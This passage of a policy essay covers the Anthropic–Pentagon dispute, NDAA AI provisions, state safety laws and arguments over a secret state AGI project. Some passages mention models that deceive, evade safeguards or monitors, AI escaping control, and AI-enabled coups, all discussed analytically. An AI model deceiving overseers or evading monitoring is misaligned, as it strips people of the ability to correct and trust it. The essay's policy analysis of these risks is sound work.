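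However, foreign surveillance also collects information about Americans, so Anthropic's limit may cover less than its own argument would justify. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company has not objected to agencies using its AI on information gathered under FISA. Under one section of that act, agencies target nearly 300,000 people and organisations abroad, and in the process collect the messages of Americans in contact with them.

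### Freedom to turn down a sale

In the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), former senior national security officials made the last argument, that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses and the Pentagon may refuse to contract with it if it prefers a different product. A seller who relies on this freedom doesn't have to prove anything about reliability or surveillance. It could refuse to sell to the armed forces at all, even for a foolish reason.

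TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), from four trade associations, makes a practical argument for letting developers keep safety limits. Since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, partly to save the time and cost of developing their own. Using commercial terms lets companies meet the government's needs quickly and cheaply. The associations warned that if an agency can respond to a disagreement over those terms with a national security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. This is a prediction from groups whose members profit from keeping their own terms.

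Freedom of contract also protects the Pentagon. Hegseth may insist on "any lawful use" and turn away a supplier who refuses it, even if the supplier has good reasons. The argument does not entitle Anthropic to keep its contract or to decide how the military uses another company's model. It does count against punishing a supplier beyond ending the sale. The OpenAI and Google employees drew this distinction when they argued that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and found another AI company.

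The Pentagon could not easily switch to another developer in February. Newsday reports that, until the dispute, Anthropic was the only one of its peers approved for classified networks. Common Dreams quotes a *New York Times* report that current and former officials considered Grok, the xAI model the Pentagon was ready to bring in, inferior. According to the same report, switching would take time and almost certainly cause disruption.

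Anthropic answered the worry about dependence by offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Amodei made the offer on the terms he had already proposed, so the two limits would have stayed in force during the handover. The Pentagon would have been no worse off than before, at least until it wanted a newer model. The retired officers used the same worry to argue against Hegseth, warning that sudden uncertainty about a technology so widely embedded in military platforms could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk.

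### Unelected companies and military policy

President Trump made the accountability argument when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". But many of Anthropic's supporters also want elected people to decide. Amodei argued in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress needed to set formal guardrails. In the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, former defence officials and technology figures called for a proper democratic debate. Zeff reports that the OpenAI and Google employees described developers' own restrictions as a vital safeguard in the absence of public law. On this view, the company's limits substitute for laws that the legislature has not yet passed. Anthropic also could not enforce its limits, so "policy" is a strong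 word for them.

This reply becomes weaker as more developers adopt the same limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours, so Anthropic's refusal decided only what Anthropic sold. But more than 100 Google workers had asked for similar limits on their company's Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), and Microsoft told the court that American AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. If every leading developer held to such limits, the Pentagon would have no comparable supplier, and a handful of companies would in practice be setting policy.

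### Limits and public image

Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling". The company does have a commercial interest in looking careful, since it has built its reputation on safety, and Amodei argued his case in public while still negotiating in private. But Anthropic had both limits in place before the dispute, when they brought it much less attention, and it lost the Pentagon agreement because it kept them.

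A company might still decide that its reputation is worth more than that, and outsiders can't determine its motives. Those motives don't affect whether Claude can reliably pick targets or whether the law covers purchased data. They matter more to how long the limits will last, because a company that keeps a limit to protect its image may drop it once customers stop caring.

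## The case for limits set by legislatures

Anthropic can drop a usage limit whenever it chooses, and Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on his own. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that writing the rules for military AI is Congress's job, not theirs. His main reason is that contract terms change with each negotiation. One supplier may win a limit that the next concedes a week later, and a new defence secretary or chief executive can reopen the matter. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, and it binds both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

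Legislation would also answer Hegseth's objection to unelected executives, and it could close the gap in surveillance law that Anthropic cited. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October, Allison McManus called on Congress to act through the annual defence bill.

The weak point of limits set by legislatures is that members of Congress know less than the Pentagon or AI developers about technical matters, such as how often a model misreads a target. Congress can set the aim of a rule, but it usually leaves the details to others, and on military matters that normally means the Pentagon. How much a statute restrains the Pentagon therefore depends on how many of the details Congress decides itself.

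### What Congress required for 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. Smith (2026) notes in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that Congress has passed one every year since 1961. Lawmakers therefore use it for measures that might never pass alone. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) give two examples in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The act for fiscal 2019 in effect barred the government from using Huawei, and the act for fiscal 2026 banned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI product.

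The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, three weeks before Hegseth issued his AI strategy. It has nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

Section 1535 orders the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for far more capable systems, including artificial general intelligence. The act doesn't define that term, but Lawfare describes it as AI that could automate most jobs now requiring human thought. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. By 31 January 2027 it must send Congress a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems, with guardrails to keep humans making the decisions and prevent misuse. It must also assess where adversaries' AI is heading.

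Congress gave the committee a broad task but few resources. It has no staff or budget of its own, needs to meet only once every three months, and expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues estimate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had met the 1 April deadline for creating the committee, although the law does not require an announcement.

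Section 1533 comes closer to addressing whether a model is safe to use. A team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing the department's models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum standard for any of these. The framework is due in June 2027, and the team has until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so the first assessments may well cover models that did not exist when Congress wrote the section.

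The definition of a "major" system also has a gap. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year inside the Pentagon and excludes those used purely for research and testing. A classified planning tool with 50 users would fall outside it. Basumallik and colleagues think it plausible that some of the most powerful systems, used for some of the most consequential jobs, will have only a few users.

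Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Section 1061 now requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, describes the weapon and estimates how long the waiver will last. Earlier acts already required a briefing whenever the directive changes and yearly reports, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

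None of this prevents a waiver. The weapon could be in use for a month before anyone in Congress hears of it, and the Pentagon need not send a new notice if the waiver lasts longer than estimated, though Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring one. Still, an official who must give written reasons to a committee that controls his budget has more cause to be careful than he had under the directive alone.

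Section 1513 of the act tells the Pentagon to write security standards for AI contractors, and to weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth had announced the result in his memorandum before his officials could weigh the two. Congress can ask the officials to show their reasoning, but it did not tell them what conclusion to reach.

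### The Senate and House proposals for 2027

The dispute with Anthropic helped prompt several bills. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists proposals from the Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly. Two more Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced theirs on 8 June. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, finished a draft defence act that largely followed their proposal. Limits on military AI can evidently win support from both parties.

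The bills differ in ways that would matter in practice. One competing Senate bill, S. 4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention once activated. The Pentagon's directive says "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", its definition could cover a system that only selects targets and leaves the strike to a person. Access Now and other groups had criticized a similar use of Claude in March.

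According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary, its draft would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law. The House gave the Pentagon more freedom. The main differences, drawing also on the House Armed Services Committee's list of sections, are these:

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Makes the review process law, with testing criteria and prohibited uses | Gives the Pentagon a year to update its own policy |
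| Human role | Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it | The Pentagon must have procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force |
| Failures | A central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Speed | A department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" | A framework for deploying AI models rapidly |

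The House committee's version is looser, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, because lawmakers worry about AI-generated target lists.

The Senate draft also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is the firmest rule in either text, since it has no "appropriate level" to argue about. But it is narrow: the committee did not adopt the ban Gillibrand wanted on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and a president could still decide on a launch after reading an AI system's assessment of whether an attack was under way.

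The Senate committee kept the directive's standard for everything short of nuclear launch, requiring people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, reads it as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. On that reading, a commander could study an area, decide to release the weapon, and let it find its own targets. The Senate draft would therefore allow what Anthropic's contract forbade. Liang describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and its text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

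A flexible phrase has advantages, because a statute that fixed one level of supervision for both missile defence and drones over a city would be wrong for at least one of them. The Senate committee tried to make the phrase more definite by listing required features for every system: a way for operators to supervise it and to intervene or shut it down, a fail-safe return to manual control, enough data for operators to monitor it, and records of how it selected targets. An inspector could check most of these. The records are harder to check if the system uses a language model, because a log can capture the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody can reliably tell from its weights why it chose one target over another.

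The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for testing and would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to test does little if the office lacks the staff to carry it out, so the funding decision may matter more than the wording of the duty.

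The draft is weaker on domestic surveillance, where its protections are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Anthropic's argument about purchased data would therefore largely hold even if Congress passed the Senate committee's text unchanged.

### Reports from contractors

Another part of the Senate draft, Section 1634, would put duties on developers. As reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), it applies to contractors whose Pentagon AI contracts total at least $100 million, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a developer that has. This covers prime contractors that use another company's model, which would have to get the required information from the model's developer.

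The contractor would report its security measures when it bids, certify every 90 days that the report is still accurate, and disclose "materially concerning" behaviour by its models, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. It would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of an acute national security risk, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. S. 4656, another competing bill, has a longer list of concerning behaviour, which includes chemical and biological weapons capabilities and automated research towards more powerful AI.

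Unlike Anthropic's usage limits, this disclosure rule would leave the government free to use a model after learning of its faults. Congress would still get information that it now receives only if a company or an official volunteers it.

### The final text and the pace of Congress

The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of beginning work on its bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes.

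The House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page final text on 8 December 2026. It was not yet law. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap bill to keep the government funded, so Smith said the two chambers were on different paths.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme, in section 234, for software that automatically checks the security of AI systems' data. Section 218 revises an alternative route for testing certain weapons programmes, a change the Senate committee had also proposed. Neither section limits autonomous weapons or surveillance. Both committees had placed their main AI rules in later titles, on cyberspace, and those rules are best treated as proposals until a signed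 act confirms them.

Eleven months after Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause, Congress's limits were still not law, and two courts had already ruled on his exclusion of Anthropic. Even after a bill was signed, officials would have 180 days under the Senate draft to write the contractor reporting rules, and a year under the House version to update the weapons policy. A developer that dropped its own limits in January 2026, trusting Congress to replace them, would have gone without protection all year.

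The yearly cycle reduces this problem because Congress can correct a bad rule in the next act. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons should expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them. But legislators also try to add other measures to a bill that must pass, and each addition gives the two chambers something else to disagree about. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one such attempt in September.

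### Secret uses

A statute restrains the Pentagon only if somebody can find out that officials have broken it. Members of the defence committees can receive classified briefings, which gives them an advantage over courts, journalists and developers. But they see what officials choose to report, and their small staff has to follow the whole department. Section 1061 is well designed in this respect, because it requires an unclassified notice and allows secret details only in an annex.

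Contractors can't fully make up for what officials leave out. The Senate draft would require them to report alarming behaviour by their models, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude on classified networks. It could report what it learned from its own tests and from civilian customers. Reports of failures in the field would have to come from the Pentagon, whose officials would decide what counts as a failure.

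Enforcement is harder still. A company can in principle sue over a broken contract term, but if the Pentagon breaks a statutory limit on surveillance, the people it watched probably won't know, and courts will usually hear only people who can show a personal injury. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), members of Congress can seldom sue in their own names either. Presidents of both parties have also claimed that some statutory limits intrude on their powers as commander-in-chief. But Congress can refuse funds for a programme until the Pentagon complies, which is a stronger sanction than any developer has, as long as a majority wants to use it.

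Contract limits and statutory limits therefore fail in different ways, which is a reason to have both. Rozenshtein's argument about who should have the final word is strong, but it doesn't follow that a developer must give up its own terms while Congress is still deciding.

### State laws on safety frameworks

States cannot tell the armed forces how to fight, but they can regulate the companies that supply them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Such frameworks used to be voluntary, but the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger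 of death or serious injury.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The law follows a similar model, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws leave the content of the framework mostly to the developer. A company may not quietly break a promise in its framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it finds the promise inconvenient. In California, it must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

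The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, not the kind of usage policy that the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over. SB 53 requires developers to publish restrictions that apply to a model's users in general, but it does not require them to keep special terms for one customer. Anthropic could therefore have accepted every Pentagon demand without violating SB 53.

In SB 53, California's legislature also made exceptions for the federal government. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A Pentagon contract could therefore displace part of SB 53, but only if the company could not obey both. An "any lawful use" clause would not create such a conflict, because a developer can sign one and still publish and follow its framework. A contract that required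 delivery before the developer had finished the tests promised in its framework might well do so. This exception is an odd weakness in a law meant to make safety promises binding, since it lets a company and one large customer avoid some of the law's requirements by contract.

Congress could go further and override the state laws. MeriTalk reports that negotiators left such a measure out of the 2026 defence act after strong resistance from both parties, despite President Trump's support. Basumallik and colleagues expected that its backers might try again in the 2027 act. Trump cannot override state laws by executive order. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the laws stand unless a judge blocks them or Congress overrides them.

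### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive AI statute of any major power, but its legislators left out the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a private company.

The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses mostly for constitutional reasons. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Union had little power to regulate it. The act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The constitutional reason is stronger than the one about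 international law, because the law of war requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians but contains no procedure for testing a model before an army buys it.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a police force takes over a system built for an army, the act applies to that use. A system sold for both civilian and military work must also comply. Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks from them, and selling the same model to a defence ministry does not cancel that duty. A European army that adapts a commercial model may therefore benefit from safety work that the act required for civilians. Limits on what the army then does with the model have to come from its parliament, its ministry or the developer's contract.

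## The case for secrecy and state control of the most capable AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks private companies should not go on building the most capable models, though every party to the dispute has so far assumed they will. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls a government project the only sane option.

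He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, rather than be nationalised outright. The government would treat the venture much as the Pentagon treats Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

### Theft, rivalry and the chain of command

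Aschenbrenner's case begins with the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that a large model's weights may take up terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. It describes a fortress-like data centre as the remedy, modelled on the sealed rooms where officials handle the most sensitive secrets. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. He wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, limits on their freedom to leave, and state protection of the data centres. He also sees this as a safety measure, because a developer's precautions achieve little if a thief can run the same model without them.

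This is the most persuasive part of his case, but it supports guarding the weights more than merging the companies. In June 2026 the White House told security agencies to offer willing developers much of the same help: threat intelligence, personnel vetting, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better physical and computer security for data centres. A merged project would also put everything worth stealing in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about the government's existing review of new models, which could gather sensitive details in federal systems that attackers would target. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union despite the project's guards, censors and remote site.

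Physical security also does not prevent distillation, in which one developer queries another's model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. In April, the White House accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A state project could prevent it by not selling the model. Aschenbrenner accepts that civilian uses would then have to wait until the initial danger had passed, as nuclear power came after the bomb and the Boeing 707 came after the company's military bombers.

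He argues that a company that stops to fix a safety problem loses ground to one that doesn't, so all of them may rush through the most dangerous period. In his view, a single project with a lead over China could use part of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when test results looked ambiguous. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions.

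The argument depends on the people in charge wanting to use the United States' lead over China to slow down and work on safety. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, only that the alternative is worse. Since he wrote, Hegseth has told the Pentagon to treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Even with no domestic competitor, an official with that instruction would still be in a race with China that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win.

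The last part of the case is about who should command the AI. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive who controls superintelligence to one who controls the nuclear arsenal, and would rather trust courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. Hegseth's officials make the same argument about military use of AI, and Aschenbrenner extends it to all AI development. Under his plan the state would be both developer and customer, so no outside company would have a usage policy to defend.

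Others have since reached similar conclusions. In late 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports public ownership because he distrusts the companies' owners, whom he calls oligarchs. By December 2026 the government had not merged any laboratories, but it had started the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department runs a platform for AI-assisted science and manufacturing subject to classification rules (order in Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). President Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Task Force".

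### Sabotage and concentrated power

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the best-known reply with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the idea of a single dominant project the "Monopoly Strategy" and expect it to provoke an attack:

1. Satellites can easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips.
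2. Rival states would fear the project's success, which could put them at America's mercy, and also its failure, since an AI that escaped control would endanger them too.
3. Sabotage is fairly cheap, and ranges from covert interference with a training run to a missile strike on the data centre.
4. A rival would therefore act before the project finished.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They also note that many of the researchers such a compound would need are Chinese nationals, which is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's vetting. But they share his worry about theft and want governments to help keep the weights of the most capable models from terrorists and rogue states.

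The sabotage argument is a weaker guide to ownership than it seems, because it also applies to private companies. A satellite can photograph a private data centre just as easily, and China would have reason to fear any American company that was close to superintelligence. A declared state project would still be a plainer threat, because it would remove doubt about who would control the result. Secrecy adds another danger, because rivals who can't tell how far the project has got may strike on a guess. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to have some view into one another's data centres, which a fully secret project would prevent.

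They also doubt that states in a race would be careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They warn that officials afraid of losing to a rival might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI.

Other critics fear the project's own leaders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a country has always required many people's help, and that AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Aschenbrenner trusts generals to disobey illegal orders, a check that disappears if the orders go to software. He could answer that a private chief executive with the same software would be at least as dangerous. He also wants Congress involved and the Senate to confirm the project's main officials, and recalls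 that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. These measures would be a real check on who runs the project but a weaker one on its daily work, because legislators would learn about that work from the people they were supposed to be checking.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes the prospect of such a project seriously without endorsing it, and warns that a careless or insecure one might damage national security more than the present arrangement does. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether and observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management in the name of safety and security.

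### What officials can classify

Aschenbrenner's project would need contracts and perhaps new statutes, because the government's ordinary power to classify information does not cover most private work. That power rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order appears to remain in force, although any president can replace it without Congress's approval.

Under the order, officials can classify information that others produce for the government, as well as information the government owns, produces or controls. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The classifying official must be able to describe the damage its release would do. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, it should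 stay unclassified.

The order does not cover a company's own model, but it does cover a custom model that the Pentagon pays for, because the developer produces it for the government. It probably also covers a model fine-tuned on classified documents, since the weights may retain some of what the documents contain. When government staff test a commercial model, they produce the results themselves, so officials can classify their findings about a product that millions of people use, even though they cannot classify the product itself.

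The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The rule is good but weakly enforced. People with access to a secret may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but outsiders rarely know there is anything to challenge. An official who wants to hide a mistake can usually justify the classification by pointing to a genuine military detail in the same file.

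Routine makes this worse, because once a classification guide lists a type of AI test result as secret, staff will mark every later result of that type without weighing it afresh. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand of these guides, the detailed instructions that staff follow, when the order was new. Officials also have discretion over what to release. In July 2026, the president gave one of his officials, Bill Pulte, a free hand to declassify, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*. An administration with that much freedom can publish the test results that suit it and keep the rest secret.

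### Secrecy laws that reach private work

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act places all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on the production of their fuel, in a restricted category until the government removes it. This applies no matter who produced the data, and no official has to classify it first. Lawyers call such information "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would be holding a state secret.

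Congress could pass such a law for AI but has not. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One practical flaw in comparing AI to the bomb is that bomb design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas the methods that make a model better at planning a strike also make it better at planning deliveries. A born-secret rule for powerful AI would either cover much of what universities teach or need a definition that engineering advances could make obsolete within months. The existing act may still matter if a model works out how to build a nuclear weapon, because the act already covers that information.

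The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, through the patent system. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts a year, as the Federal Register (2025) explains, but the agency can renew it repeatedly.

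The number of secrecy orders has been growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows 6,471 in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy asked for 168 of the new ones and the Air Force for 113. By the end of fiscal 2025 the total was 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* counts 102 new orders and 30 removals in 2025, which accounts exactly for the rise. These totals don't show how many of the orders involve AI.

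Only 18 of the 2025 orders fell on private inventors with no government ties. The Federation of American Scientists called earlier orders of this kind constitutionally suspect because they are a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. AI developers can easily avoid the act, which applies to people who file for patents, by keeping their training methods as trade secrets. The act is more likely to hurt a small firm that invents a safety technique with military uses, such as a way to detect tampering with a model, and needs a patent to attract investors.

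### The Progressive case and the Green Run

The government has tested the born-secret rule against the press only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons.

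The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren barred publication while the case went on. He accepted that the article was not a construction manual, but thought that it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner and that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could never be undone. The court heard parts of the argument in secret. Morland and the editors had declined security clearances, so they could not read some of the papers in their own case. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, the article came out in November, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

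An AI researcher who found a dangerous ability in a commercial model would be in a stronger position than Morland, because the government would have no nuclear statute to rely on. The government would have to meet the standard of the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. But Warren's order lasted about six months before it failed, and after a similar delay, a developer may already have replaced the model that the researcher wanted to warn about.

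Judge Warren's fear of irreversible harm was reasonable, and some AI findings, such as working instructions for a new pathogen, would justify it. But secrecy has also hidden dangers from the people exposed to them. In December 1949 the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from the air, so workers processed uranium fuel after only about 16 days of cooling, a fraction of the usual time, when much more of its radioactive iodine remained.

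Iodine falls on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid. Families downwind could have protected themselves by not drinking local milk for a few weeks, but nobody told them. The Energy Department released the documents in 1986, after pressure from journalists and residents. A large federal study later found no sign that thyroid disease in the area rose with the estimated dose. The Green Run may therefore have made few people ill, but officials did not know that in 1949.

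The Green Run involved a real military secret, since the Soviet Union would have liked to know what American instruments could detect. A warning about milk would have revealed much less, and officials could have given it while keeping the instruments' capabilities secret. Many findings about AI can be divided in the same way. If a model can evade the software that monitors it, an enemy could use the details, but a hospital running the same model needs to know only that its monitor is unreliable.

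### Testing AI models in secret

Secret testing can make public products safer. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude in a Top Secret setting to see what it could reveal about nuclear weapons. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its technical staff could use. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. It described the work publicly in August 2025. A private laboratory could hardly have done this alone, because the law bars it from holding the knowledge needed to judge Claude's answers.

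The Commerce Department tests models more broadly through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, partly in classified settings, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Digital Policy Alert, developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. By May 2026 the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, The Decoder reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

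The president's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The order requires a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model. The order creates no licensing requirement. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its own model scored. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected to a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He pointed out that a company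 can't refuse the label even if it declines the programme.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. In August officials went further and withheld the finished framework that explains how the programme works, although it was not classified, The Next Web reports. The public and much of the industry do not know which models are covered or which partners get early access, according to Fortune (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that the rules for such an important technology should not be both secret and voluntary. By late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top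 official says*).

The programme may also be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He calls this something "like a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has been slowing AI in private despite telling the Pentagon that "speed wins". This might well make people safer, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back the right models, treated rival companies alike, or missed something.

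VandeHei's main story is a harder case for critics of secrecy. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. The NSA then publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They added that the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat.

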